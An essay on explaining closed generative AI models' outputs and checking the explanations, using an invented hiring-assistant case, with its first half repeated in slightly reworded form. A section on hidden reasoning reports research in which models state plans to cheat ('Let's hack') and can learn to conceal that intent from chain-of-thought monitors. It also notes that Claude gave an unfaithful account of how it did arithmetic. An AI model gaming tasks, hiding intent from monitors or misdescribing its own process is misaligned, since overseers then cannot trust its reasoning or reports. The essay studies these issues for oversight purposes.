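# Explaining closed generative AI models and checking the explanations

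## What explaining a generative model's output involves

Generative AI models are programs that produce text, images, sound or video in response to a request. Many of the most widely used ones, including those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, are closed, meaning that the company keeps the model on its own servers and outsiders can only send it requests and receive its outputs. Explainable AI is the research field that tries to make the reasons behind AI outputs understandable to people. *Explainable AI Reloaded* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2024) defines the field broadly, so that explaining an output means answering a why-question about it.

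An invented example illustrates most of the difficulties in explaining a closed model's output and checking the explanation. An employer uses a hiring assistant built on a closed model. The employer's software sends the model a job description, some instructions and an applicant's CV, and the model returns a 200-word assessment. The assessment mentions limited experience of managing budgets and recommends against an interview, and the applicant asks why.

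### From prompt to text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the words "So long and thanks for", after which "all" has a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33 and "your" 0.15. The software picks one token, say "all", adds it to the text and runs the computation again. Now "the" has the highest probability, at 0.77. The software repeats these steps to produce the whole answer.

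The probabilities depend on two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. The developer sets the weights by training the model on an enormous body of text, adjusting them whenever it predicts incorrectly, and later training it further to follow instructions. Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download and run), has 405 billion weights. Activations are the intermediate values that the model computes from its weights for a particular input, so they change with every prompt.

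Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give a toy version small enough to work by hand. A customer-service model has the text "refund order please" and four possible next tokens: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification, or deny the request. The activations at the last step are just two numbers, 1.0 and 0.5. The weights for "look up the order" are 2.0 and 1.0, so its score is 2.0 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.5 = 2.5. The other three tokens score 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. A standard formula turns scores into probabilities:

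$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and the temperature $T$ controls how far the probabilities spread out. At a temperature of 1, the four tokens get about 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%. The chance of "deny the request" rises to 8% at a temperature of 2 and falls to 0.1% at 0.5. The software then uses a random number to draw a token, which is called sampling. So at a temperature of 1, roughly one run in fifty denies the refund, even though the prompt and the scores are the same every time.

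If the weights, the prompt, the settings, the computing conditions and the random numbers all stay the same, the output repeats. A customer of a closed model controls only some of these. Hydari and Iqbal point out that the probabilities can shift slightly depending on which other requests the company's servers process in the same batch.

Many image generators work by diffusion instead. In *Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI)*, Schneider (2024) describes how developers add noise to pictures in small steps until only noise is left, and train the model to reverse the process. To make a new picture, the model starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by the text of the request. The starting noise introduces chance into the result.

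Each token depends only on the tokens before it, so if the hiring assessment gives its recommendation first and its reasons afterwards, the written reasons cannot have produced the recommendation. Putting the reasons first allows them to influence the recommendation but does not ensure that they do. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers examined the activations of Claude 3.5 Haiku while it completed a rhyming couplet. Before the second line began, the activations already represented "rabbit", the word that would end it. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the line ended in "habit" instead. A verdict on an applicant might likewise be represented before the first sentence of reasons appears, though choosing a rhyme is far simpler than judging a CV.

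### Transparency, explanation and understanding

If the applicant asks why their CV led to a particular recommendation, the employer might reply that it uses a model from a well-known supplier, that the supplier publishes a safety report, and that a manager signs off every rejection. This is transparency, meaning information about how the companies operate. The applicant may be glad to have it, but it does not explain the recommendation.

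*Explainable Generative AI* (2026), a review of 63 articles from the University of Jyväskylä, also distinguishes openness about a system from reasons for an output, but adds that transparency is widely considered a prerequisite for explanation. That seems too strong for single outputs. Someone who knows nothing about the training data can still change one line of the CV, run the assistant again and see whether the output changes. It is also possible to read every document the supplier has published without learning what counted against this applicant.

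Understanding the model as a whole is a much larger task than explaining one output. It requires knowing how the model represents things and what general procedures it uses to turn input into output. Even the developers know little about this. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it does not understand how models do most of what they do. Its tracing method captured only a fraction of the computation, even on short, simple prompts, and a person needed a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of a few dozen words. Explaining one output does not require this understanding. One can establish that a three-year gap in the CV led to the application's rejection without knowing how the model represents employment gaps.

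### Faithfulness and plausibility

Researchers judge explanations by their plausibility and their faithfulness, which are easy to confuse. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the process that led to the output.

An explanation's plausibility and its faithfulness to the model's computation can differ widely. When Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude added 36 and 59, they found two parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the answer and the other determining the last digit, which together gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the schoolbook method of adding the units and carrying the 1, which is plausible but not faithful. A printout of every multiplication the model performed for that sum would be completely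 faithful, but it would convince nobody because nobody could read it.

Anthropic suggests that the mismatch arises because the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic in its own way, without such examples. If so, the mismatch will not go away just because models get better at their tasks, since it occurred here even though the sum was correct.

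Jacovi and Goldberg warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. The hiring case raises the same problem in a milder form. Suppose the employer passes on the remark about budgets, and the applicant spends six months on a finance course. If the assistant then rejects the new application as well, because the real reason both times was the gap in the CV, the explanation has done more harm than a vaguer one would have.

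They also argue that no reader can tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, since a reader who already understood the model would not need one. Checking an explanation requires tests on the model itself. They do not expect any explanation to pass perfectly, because one short enough to be useful leaves things out and so will not match the model's behavior on some inputs. They call the strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn". They propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for the use at hand, a view that *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) also adopts. For example, the account of the two parallel paths is much more faithful than "carry the 1", although the method that produced it misses part of the computation.

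### Three sources of opacity

A faithful answer is hard to get because algorithms are opaque. In 2016 Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of this opacity, and her division is still in use. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) summarises them as deliberate secrecy by companies or states, the gap between people who can read and write code and people who cannot, and the opacity that machine learning produces when it operates at scale. Separating them matters because each needs a different remedy.

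All three keep the applicant from getting an answer. The supplier keeps the weights secret, and the employer, a separate company that makes its own decision, may well keep its instructions to the assistant secret too. Disclosure would solve both problems. But the applicant would need an expert to make any use of the weights, and the expert would face hundreds of billions of numbers, none of which carries a label such as "employment gap". Only better methods of analysis would help with that.

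*The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) argues that building explanation facilities into a system can address both the reader's lack of skill and the mismatch between machine processing and human reasoning. This works only if the explanations are faithful. Smooth but unfaithful explanations leave the model as opaque as before and lead people to stop asking how it works.

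Opinions differ on how much the last of Burrell's sources matters. Ehsan and Riedl think opening up a large language model would do little for ordinary users, because raw weights and activations mean nothing to most people and knowing what makes one artificial neuron respond gives them nothing to act on. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, the legal scholars Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue that people often overstate technical opacity, since a company can disclose a good deal about even the most inscrutable system, including its error rates and the characteristics of its training data. They add that companies can claim trade secrecy to hide poor decisions.

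I think these positions are compatible because disclosure can serve different purposes. Error rates show how well a system decides across many cases, but not why it decided a particular case as it did. Scale remains an obstacle to explaining a single decision even when nothing is kept secret.

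## What explaining a generative model's output involves

Generative AI models produce text, images, sound or video in response to a request. Many of the most widely used ones, including those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, are closed, meaning that the company keeps the model on its own servers and outsiders can only send it requests and receive its outputs. Explaining an output means answering a why-question about it. *Explainable AI Reloaded* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2024) uses this broad definition for explainable AI, the research field that tries to make the reasons behind AI outputs understandable to people.

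An invented example shows most of the difficulties of explaining a closed model's output and checking the explanation. An employer uses a hiring assistant built on a closed model. The employer's software sends the model a job description, instructions and an applicant's CV, and the model returns a 200-word assessment. The assessment mentions little experience of managing budgets and recommends against an interview. The applicant asks why.

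### From prompt to text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example "So long and thanks for", after which "all" has a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33 and "your" 0.15. The software picks one token, say "all", adds it to the text and runs the computation again. Now "the" has the highest probability, 0.77. The software repeats these steps to produce a whole answer.

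The probabilities depend on two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Weights are set during training. The developer runs the model over a very large body of text, adjusts the weights to reduce its prediction errors, and later trains the model further to follow instructions. Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download and run), has 405 billion weights. Activations are the intermediate values that the model computes from its weights and each input, so they change with every prompt.

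Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give a toy version small enough to work by hand. A customer-service model has the text "refund order please" and four possible next tokens: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification, or deny the request. The activations at the last step are just two numbers, 1.0 and 0.5. The weights for "look up the order" are 2.0 and 1.0, so its score is 2.0 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.5 = 2.5. The other three tokens score 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. A standard formula turns scores into probabilities:

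$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, which controls how far the probabilities spread out. At a temperature of 1, the four tokens get about 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%. The chance of "deny the request" rises to 8% at a temperature of 2 and falls to 0.1% at 0.5. The software then draws a token using a random number, a step called sampling. So at a temperature of 1, roughly one run in fifty denies the refund, even with the same prompt and scores.

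If the weights, the prompt, the settings, the computing conditions and the random numbers all stay the same, the model produces the same output. A customer of a closed model controls only some of these. Hydari and Iqbal point out that the other requests a company's servers process in the same batch can shift the probabilities slightly.

Many image generators work by diffusion instead. Schneider's *Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI)* (2024) describes how developers add noise to pictures in small steps until only noise is left, and train the model to reverse the process. To make a new picture, the model starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by the text of the request. Because the starting noise is random, the same request can produce different pictures.

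Each token depends only on the tokens before it, so if the hiring assessment gives its recommendation first, the reasons that follow cannot have produced it. Putting the reasons first does not guarantee that they produced the recommendation either. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers examined the activations of the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model while it completed a rhyming couplet. Before the second line began, the activations already represented "rabbit", the word that would end it. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the line ended in "habit" instead. A verdict on an applicant might also form before the first reason is written, though choosing a rhyme is far simpler than judging a CV.

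### Transparency, explanation and understanding

The employer might answer the applicant's question by saying that it uses a model from a well-known supplier, that the supplier publishes a safety report, and that a manager approves every rejection. This is transparency, information about how the companies operate. The applicant may welcome this information, but it does not explain why this CV led to this recommendation.

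*Explainable Generative AI* (2026), a review from the University of Jyväskylä, makes the same distinction between openness about a system and reasons for an output, but adds that many regard transparency as a prerequisite for explanation. That seems too strong for single outputs, because someone who knows nothing about the training data can still change one line of the CV, run the assistant again and learn something from the result. A person could also read every document the supplier has published without learning what counted against this applicant.

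Explaining one output does not require understanding the model as a whole, meaning how it represents things and by what general procedures it gets from input to output. One can establish that a three-year gap in the CV caused the rejection without knowing how the model represents employment gaps. Understanding the whole model is a much larger task, and even the developers know little about it. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it does not understand how models do most of what they do. Its tracing method captured only a fraction of the computation on short, simple prompts, and a person needed a few hours to make sense of the result for a prompt of a few dozen words.

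### Faithfulness and plausibility

Researchers judge explanations by their plausibility and their faithfulness, which are easy to confuse. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the process that led to the output.

An explanation's plausibility and its faithfulness can differ widely. Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude added 36 and 59 and found two parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the answer and one fixing the last digit, which together gave 95. When they asked Claude how it had reached the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding the units and carrying the 1. That explanation is plausible but not faithful. A printout of every multiplication the model performed for the sum would be completely faithful, but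 it would be too long for anyone to read and so would not convince anyone.

Anthropic suggests that the mismatch arises because the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had no such examples of how to do arithmetic internally, so it developed its own method. If that is right, the problem will not go away just because models get better at their tasks, since the mismatch occurred even though the sum was correct.

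Jacovi and Goldberg warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. In the hiring case, the harm is milder, but such an explanation could still leave the applicant worse off than no explanation. If the employer passes on the remark about budgets, the applicant might spend six months on a finance course, only for the assistant to reject the new application because of the gap in the CV, which was also why it rejected the first one.

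They also argue that readers cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, since a reader who already understood the model would not need one. Explanations therefore have to be checked with tests on the model itself. They do not expect any explanation to be perfectly faithful, because one short enough to be useful leaves things out and will not match the model's behavior on some inputs. They call the strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn". They propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for its intended use, an approach that *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) also uses. For example, the account of the two parallel paths is much more faithful than "carry the 1", but it still comes from a method that misses part of the computation.

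### Where the opacity comes from

In 2016 Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in algorithms, and researchers still use her division. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) summarises the sources as deliberate secrecy by companies or states, the gap between people who can write code and people who cannot, and the opacity that machine learning produces at scale. Burrell's division is useful because each source needs a different remedy.

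Secrecy, lack of expertise and the model's complexity all keep the applicant from getting an answer. The supplier keeps the weights secret, and the employer may well decide separately to keep its instructions to the assistant secret too. Disclosure would solve both problems, but the applicant would need an expert to examine the weights. The expert would then face billions of numbers with no labels such as "employment gap", and only better methods of analysis would help to interpret them.

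*The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) argues that building explanation facilities into a system can address both the reader's lack of skill and the mismatch between machine processing and human reasoning. This is true only if the explanations are faithful. Fluent but unfaithful explanations leave the model as opaque as before and give people a reason to stop asking how it works.

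Scholars disagree about how much the scale of a system matters. Ehsan and Riedl think that opening up a large language model would achieve little for ordinary users, because raw weights and activations mean nothing to most people, and knowing what makes one artificial neuron respond gives them nothing to act on. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, the legal scholars Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue that people often overstate technical opacity, since a company can disclose a good deal about even the most inscrutable system, such as its error rates and the characteristics of its training data. They add that companies can use trade secrecy to hide bad design. Both positions can be right, because they concern different questions. Error rates show how well a system decides across many cases, but not why it decided a particular case as it did. Scale makes individual decisions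 hard to explain even without secrecy.

### Why generative AI is harder to explain than earlier AI

Researchers developed most explanation methods for classifiers, which sort an input into one of a few categories, such as spam or not spam. Schneider gives eight reasons why generative models are harder to explain. Outsiders have no access to the internals or training data of the main commercial models. An output may result from a long exchange, so an explanation has to cover the person as well as the model. The systems are larger and more complicated, with many data sources, several stages of training and attached tools such as search engines. The outputs are complex, the explanations are hard to evaluate, and the users range from schoolchildren to specialists. An explanation can be offensive or biased even when the output is not. When a model explains itself, the explanation can contain the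 same kinds of invented facts and faulty reasoning as its other output. The point about faulty reasoning has become dated since 2024, but the list as a whole has held up well.

Three of the eight difficulties largely determine what anyone can do for the rejected applicant. Lack of access, which is the same as Burrell's deliberate secrecy, rules out every method that needs weights or activations. Complex outputs would be hard to explain even if the supplier published everything. A classifier would have returned only "reject", leaving one decision to explain. The assessment contains a recommendation, a tone, a choice of which past jobs to mention and a sentence about budgets, and each needs its own explanation. This complexity also makes explanations hard to evaluate. With a classifier, a researcher can check whether an explanation is good enough to recover the category the model chose, but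 there is often no such benchmark for a 200-word text.

### What the applicant, the employer and an auditor need

A correct answer to the applicant identifies what in the model's input led to the recommendation. That input includes the job description and the employer's instructions as well as the CV. The answer must also hold up when tested. If the answer is the three-year gap, an otherwise identical CV without the gap should get a noticeably better recommendation, while rewording the hobbies should make no difference.

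Sampling complicates the explanation because the model could have produced many different outputs from the same input. The Jyväskylä review therefore argues that explaining a generative model means explaining the whole range of likely outputs, not justifying a single one. The applicant, though, received one assessment and lost one interview. A workable answer gives the reason for that assessment and says how consistently the model reaches the same recommendation. Suppose the employer runs the same file a hundred times. If 97 runs recommend against an interview, the gap may be a nearly complete explanation. If only 55 do, the answer also has to say that another run might well have recommended an interview.

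The applicant needs an answer they can act on, by correcting a mistake, contesting the decision, or fixing a weakness before applying elsewhere. Ehsan and Riedl call this actionability. The employer must decide whether the reason is relevant to the job, whether to overrule the recommendation, and whether its own instructions caused the problem. Finding a line such as "prefer candidates with continuous employment" in those instructions would settle the last question without anyone looking inside the model.

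An auditor needs to examine many assessments. Cofone and Strandburg recall that Amazon built a CV-screening algorithm and discovered through testing that it systematically disadvantaged women. They propose that auditors and regulators start from the pattern of errors across groups and demand fuller disclosure where the pattern looks wrong. Even if the applicant received a fully faithful explanation that the gap in the CV decided the assessment, the auditor could still find that the assistant penalises gaps in every CV and that far more women than men have them.

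## Finding out what a closed model shows and withholds

The applicant, the employer and the supplier of the hiring assistant each have different information about the rejection. The applicant sees at most the assessment. The employer also has its own instructions and can send further requests through the supplier's application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software use another company's model. Only the supplier has the weights. Anyone who wants to explain the assessment should first list the information they can get, because each missing item rules out a particular kind of explanation.

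| Item | What outsiders usually get | What they cannot do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Output text | Yes, unless a safety filter blocks it | Explain a particular output at all |
| Token probabilities | Only for some models | See from one run how close the model came to a different output |
| Fine-tuning | Only for some models, on the company's servers | Train a known rule into the model and check whether an explanation method finds it |
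| Chain of thought | A summary at most | Read the steps between prompt and answer to see where an error came in |
| System prompt | Known to whoever wrote it, rarely to the person affected | Tell the effect of the instructions from the effect of the model |
| Exact model version | A product name, sometimes with a dated version | Repeat a test on the same model that produced the output |
| Training data | General descriptions | Trace a tendency back to the examples that taught it |
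| Weights | No | Read or change activations, and so explain the internal computation |

### What each kind of access is good for

Token probabilities reveal outputs that the model might have produced instead. In the customer-service example, a single request that returned these probabilities would show the 2% chance of denying the refund. Someone who sees only the text has to repeat the request and count the denials. The chance of seeing none in $n$ runs is $0.98^n$, which is still 13% after 100 runs. Estimating the 2% to within half a percentage point takes about 3,000 runs.

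An outsider learns less from token probabilities when the model is a reasoning model, which writes out a chain of thought before its answer, because the answer's probabilities depend on the chain of thought from that run. The model might give "reject" a 99% probability after one chain of thought and "interview" a 99% probability after another. To find out how often the assistant rejects this applicant, the employer still has to run the whole request many times.

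Customers are also losing control over sampling. Anthropic's *Thinking*, its current documentation on how Claude models reason, lists 14 models that accept only the default temperature. From the API version of 21 October 2026, a request that sets a temperature fails on every Claude model. An employer using one of these models cannot lower the temperature to check whether an applicant's rejection was the model's most likely output or a less likely one drawn by chance.

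Some companies let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples, without giving them the weights. This is useful here mainly for checking explanations. A researcher can train the model to follow a rule such as "reject applicants with a gap of over two years", and then see whether an explanation method finds the rule. If the company does not allow fine-tuning, the researcher has to test the method on another model and hope the result also holds for the closed one.

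The system prompt contains the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's text. The employer, who wrote the hiring assistant's system prompt, can delete a line, run the same CV again and compare the assessments. The applicant cannot do this, and may blame the model for a preference that the employer put in the prompt.

The exact version matters because companies replace their models often. Anthropic's documentation covers 19 Claude models, which differ even in whether a customer can switch off the reasoning. If the applicant complains six months later and the employer did not record the version, or the supplier has since retired it, any test will be on a different model. A fair result from that model would not show that the original treated the gap in the CV fairly.

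Training data could show where a tendency came from. For example, an expert might find thousands of pages of recruitment advice that treat employment gaps as a warning sign. This would help explain why the model penalises gaps in general, but it would not establish that the gap decided this case.

### Reasoning that customers pay for and cannot read

Several of the most capable closed models now reason before they answer, whether or not the customer wants them to. Anthropic does not let customers turn off reasoning on eight models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, although these models may skip it on simple requests. OpenAI rejects requests that set the reasoning effort of GPT-6.2 Astra or GPT-6.2 Sol to "none". According to OpenAI, a chain of thought may run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. A 200-word assessment is fewer than 300 tokens, so the hidden text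 can be many times longer than the text the employer receives.

Anthropic has no setting that returns the raw chain of thought. A customer can choose to receive a summary written by a different model. By default, all Claude 5 and later models return an empty field instead of a summary. Anthropic says the main benefit of this default is that the answer starts to appear sooner. A newer setting, still in beta, returns only summaries of the short progress notes that the model writes for a person watching it work.

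Asking the model to set out its reasoning in the answer may not work either. Anthropic warns that on six models, including Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, such a request may end in a refusal, which the API labels "reasoning_extraction", and directs developers to the summary instead. An ordinary question about why the assistant recommended rejection does not obviously count as such a request, but Anthropic does not specify exactly which requests do.

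OpenAI likewise does not currently expose raw reasoning, and it returns a summary only if the customer asks for one. For its latest models, customers may first have to verify their organisation. In an example from OpenAI's documentation, a model answers that the capital of France is Paris. A summariser produced the accompanying summary, but it is written in the first person and reads like the model's own working. It describes thinking about adding a hint of the city's charm, then deciding to keep the answer direct.

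Models do not always return the reasoning summaries that customers request. In *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, customers complained that they had received none from o3 and o3-pro. A reply on the company's behalf said this was known and expected under certain conditions, particularly when the request included tools. It added that OpenAI had improved summaries for its GPT-5 models and planned to bring the improvements to the older models.

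In 2025 Google stopped showing the raw reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its flagship model, and showed a simplified summary instead. VentureBeat reported that developers had relied on the raw text to find faults in their applications, and that some called the change a "massive regression". Logan Kilpatrick, a senior product manager at Google DeepMind, replied that the change was "purely cosmetic" and did not affect the model's performance. He said very few people read the reasoning in the Gemini app. He described the summaries as a first step towards giving developers reasoning through the API, which had not been possible before, and said bringing the raw text back to Google's developer tool was "something we can explore".

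More than a year later, Google's documentation still offers only summaries, and by default customers receive just the final output. Google's *Gemini thinking*, which covers models up to Gemini 4 Argon, explains how to turn summaries on and warns that they may still be empty, for instance when the model reasoned only briefly or when the reasoning involved images. Google's guide to an older version of the interface advises developers who get an unexpected response to study the summaries carefully.

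All three companies charge for the full chain of thought. One sample response in Google's documentation has 297 tokens of reasoning and 171 tokens of output, so the customer would never see over 60% of the tokens they pay for in their original form. An OpenAI customer can pay for reasoning and get no answer if the model reaches its token limit before it writes any visible text.

The companies send the model's reasoning to the customer in encrypted form. The customer's software stores it and returns it with the next message so that the model can continue from its earlier reasoning. In a long conversation, the model's input therefore includes text that the customer holds but cannot read, and an explanation that refers only to the visible messages leaves out part of that input.

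This also limits experiments. Suppose the hiring assistant asks the employer about the role, reasons about the reply, and later assesses the CV. To learn whether the reply affected the assessment, a researcher would change the reply and keep everything else the same. On GPT-6.2 and later models, OpenAI removes any reasoning that follows an edited message. Anthropic's newest models may reject the request. The researcher can rerun the conversation from the edited reply onwards, but the model then writes new reasoning, so the test cannot separate the effect of the reply from that of the new reasoning. An assistant that assesses each CV in a single request avoids this problem, which is a good reason to build one that way.

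A reasoning summary may misrepresent the chain of thought, and the chain of thought may itself misrepresent what produced the answer. Research on self-explanations examines the second problem in detail. Anthropic states that its summaries preserve the key ideas, but customers cannot check this because they never see the original. A summariser that reduces 20,000 tokens to a paragraph has to drop nearly everything, and it could easily drop a single sentence about a gap in employment.

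### Why companies hide the reasoning

OpenAI explained its policy of hiding the chain of thought when it released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* (Willison, 2024) quotes the company as weighing user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the chain of thought. It is not obvious why wanting to monitor the text would be a reason to hide it from everyone else.

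In its research on chain-of-thought monitoring, OpenAI found that reasoning models often state plainly that they plan to cheat on a task, for example by writing "Let's hack", and that a second model reading the chain of thought can flag this. But if developers apply strong pressure in training to make the chain of thought look good, the model can learn to leave out its intent and keep misbehaving. OpenAI therefore did not want to train the chain of thought to follow content policies or please users. Without that training, the text may contain things that the company does not want users to read, so OpenAI decided not to show it to them.

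The case for leaving a model's chain of thought alone is fairly strong. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) states that monitoring chains of thought can be far more effective than monitoring only a model's actions and outputs. The argument that the text should therefore be hidden is weaker, because showing it to customers does not change how the company trains the model. Showing it might create commercial pressure to tidy it up, since customers would share screenshots of offensive or embarrassing passages, but a company could resist that pressure or show the text only to customers who accept it as it is.

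OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* asks companies that host gpt-oss, an open-weight model, to return the raw chain of thought unless the customer opts out. It adds that OpenAI's own hosted models will not offer this for now. OpenAI evidently does not consider raw reasoning so dangerous or confusing that no developer should see it.

Even when a company hides a model's reasoning, training may still polish it. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses a mistake in the training of some recent OpenAI models. The programs that scored the models' work could read their chains of thought, so the scores may have rewarded reasoning that looked good. Anthropic has made the same mistake. The reviewer, who works at an AI safety research organisation outside both companies, mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis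 of the consequences. Outsiders who see only summaries of the reasoning could not have discovered the mistake.

Competition is the other long-standing reason. A rival can train its own model on the outputs of a better one, a technique called distillation. Subbarao Kambhampati, a professor of AI at Arizona State University, told VentureBeat that raw reasoning is useful for distillation. With a chain of thought, the rival's model can learn from the answer and also from the steps, which include details that the answer leaves out.

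OpenAI now presents distillation as a safety problem as well as a commercial one. *Combatting adversarial distillation*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, argues that a copied model can acquire an ability without the original's safeguards. A model that helps defenders find weaknesses in software could pass on skills equally useful for attacks, and the copy might help with requests that the original would refuse. OpenAI tested this by training models from the same starting point on its own models' outputs. Some received what users normally see (answers, reasoning summaries and tool use), and others also received the exact chains of thought. The models that received the exact chains did better, according to O'Shei's *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026).

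Anthropic gives a shorter reason, that summaries prevent misuse, and OpenAI's developer guide *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* says only "for safety". These reasons are hard to assess from outside because a company that cared only about its rivals would hide the same text. Kambhampati suggests, in what he calls a cynical view, that OpenAI may have hidden the reasoning of its early models because people would otherwise have noticed how incoherent it was.

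The argument from distillation is strongest against publishing reasoning to everyone, because a rival needs many examples to train a model on. It is much weaker against giving a rejected applicant a single chain of thought, or giving an auditor a few hundred under a confidentiality agreement. A company that also refuses those requests needs another reason, such as the cost of handling them or the risk of misleading the reader.

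### What developers and researchers lose

The main objection comes from people who have to find out why something went wrong. On Google's developer forum, one user wrote that they could not diagnose problems accurately without the raw text. Another said they had to guess why the model had failed and went round in repetitive loops trying to fix it. Willison, a software developer, called hiding details of how a model had handled his prompt a big step backwards.

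Losing access to a model's reasoning matters most with agents, which use tools to carry out long series of actions. O'Shei argues that users have paid for the reasoning and need it to trace what an agent did. He accepts that a chain of thought is not always reliable, but says it often gives the first sign that something is going wrong, sometimes early enough to stop the agent before it does something destructive. A developer who sees only the actions may not notice the problem until the agent has deleted a file.

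OpenAI's own research supports this objection. If reading the chain of thought catches misbehavior far better than watching actions and outputs, then customers who run agents have to supervise them with the worse method. OpenAI can monitor the agents for them, but it does not know what each customer wanted the agent to do, and many faults are serious only for the customer concerned.

Kambhampati doubts that users lose much when a provider hides a model's raw reasoning. He told VentureBeat that most users can't understand it, and mentioned that DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model that shows its chain of thought, produced 30 pages of "pseudo-English" for a simple planning problem. He also questions whether the text reliably reflects how the model reached its answer. He thinks a summary or an explanation written afterwards is likely to be easier to follow, though it may not match what the model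 did.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they have different uses in mind. A developer can use a chain of thought as a clue, even if it is long, messy and only partly faithful. If the hiring assistant's reasoning repeatedly mentions the phrase "continuous employment" in the instructions, the employer can delete the phrase, run the CV again and see whether the recommendation changes. A false clue wastes a few minutes. But someone who gives the applicant the same text as the reason for the rejection needs it to be true, so Kambhampati's doubts are serious for that use. Summaries suit neither use well, because they drop the small details that make good clues and can be plausible without being faithful.

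### How much companies disclose in general

Companies withhold more than their models' reasoning. The broadest survey of their openness is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have compiled since 2023. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which others build products. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 of the 23 companies contacted on 100 indicators, with one point for each indicator on which a company disclosed enough. The indicators cover how the company built the model, what the model is like, and how people use it.

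The average score was about 41 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest score in any year, followed by Writer and AI21 Labs, which also sell mainly to businesses. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba formed a middle group that averaged 36. xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each.

The fall from 58 to 41 does not directly measure how much more secretive companies became, because the researchers changed both the indicators and the set of companies in 2025. They revised the indicators for the first time, adding new topics and raising the standard for some old ones. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives the four newcomers, DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney, scores of 32, 26, 14 and 14, which means the other nine companies averaged about 49. The rise in 2024 also came partly from a change of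 method, because companies filed their own reports that year and could include previously unpublished information.

Still, some of the decline is real. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%. Of the nine companies scored in both years, seven got lower scores in the second. OpenAI fell 14 points, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Wan and colleagues also found that some companies had stopped publishing information they used to disclose. Even AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed in 2024 how much computing power and energy it used for training, but did not in 2025.

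The detailed results show that companies withheld information outsiders need to explain an output. Companies were especially secretive about training data. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero for information about the model itself, including its size, components and architecture. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to evaluate the model, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether a model solved a test problem or remembered the answer.

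A company can publish its models' weights and still disclose little else about them. The five developers that publish weights scored higher on transparency, on average, than the eight that do not, but IBM and AI21 Labs account for much of the difference. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open-weight models are among the most influential, averaged only 30. Researchers can download these three companies' models and examine every activation, but they know little about the data used to train them.

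A company's score is therefore a poor guide for someone who has to explain a particular output, because most of the indicators concern how the company operates. IBM's disclosures would help a buyer compare suppliers or a regulator write rules, and an expert could learn from them what kinds of CVs or recruitment texts a model had seen. But an expert asked why a model rejected one applicant could do more with a model from DeepSeek, which scored 32, than with a closed model from a company that had answered every question on the list.

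### Lawful routes to more information

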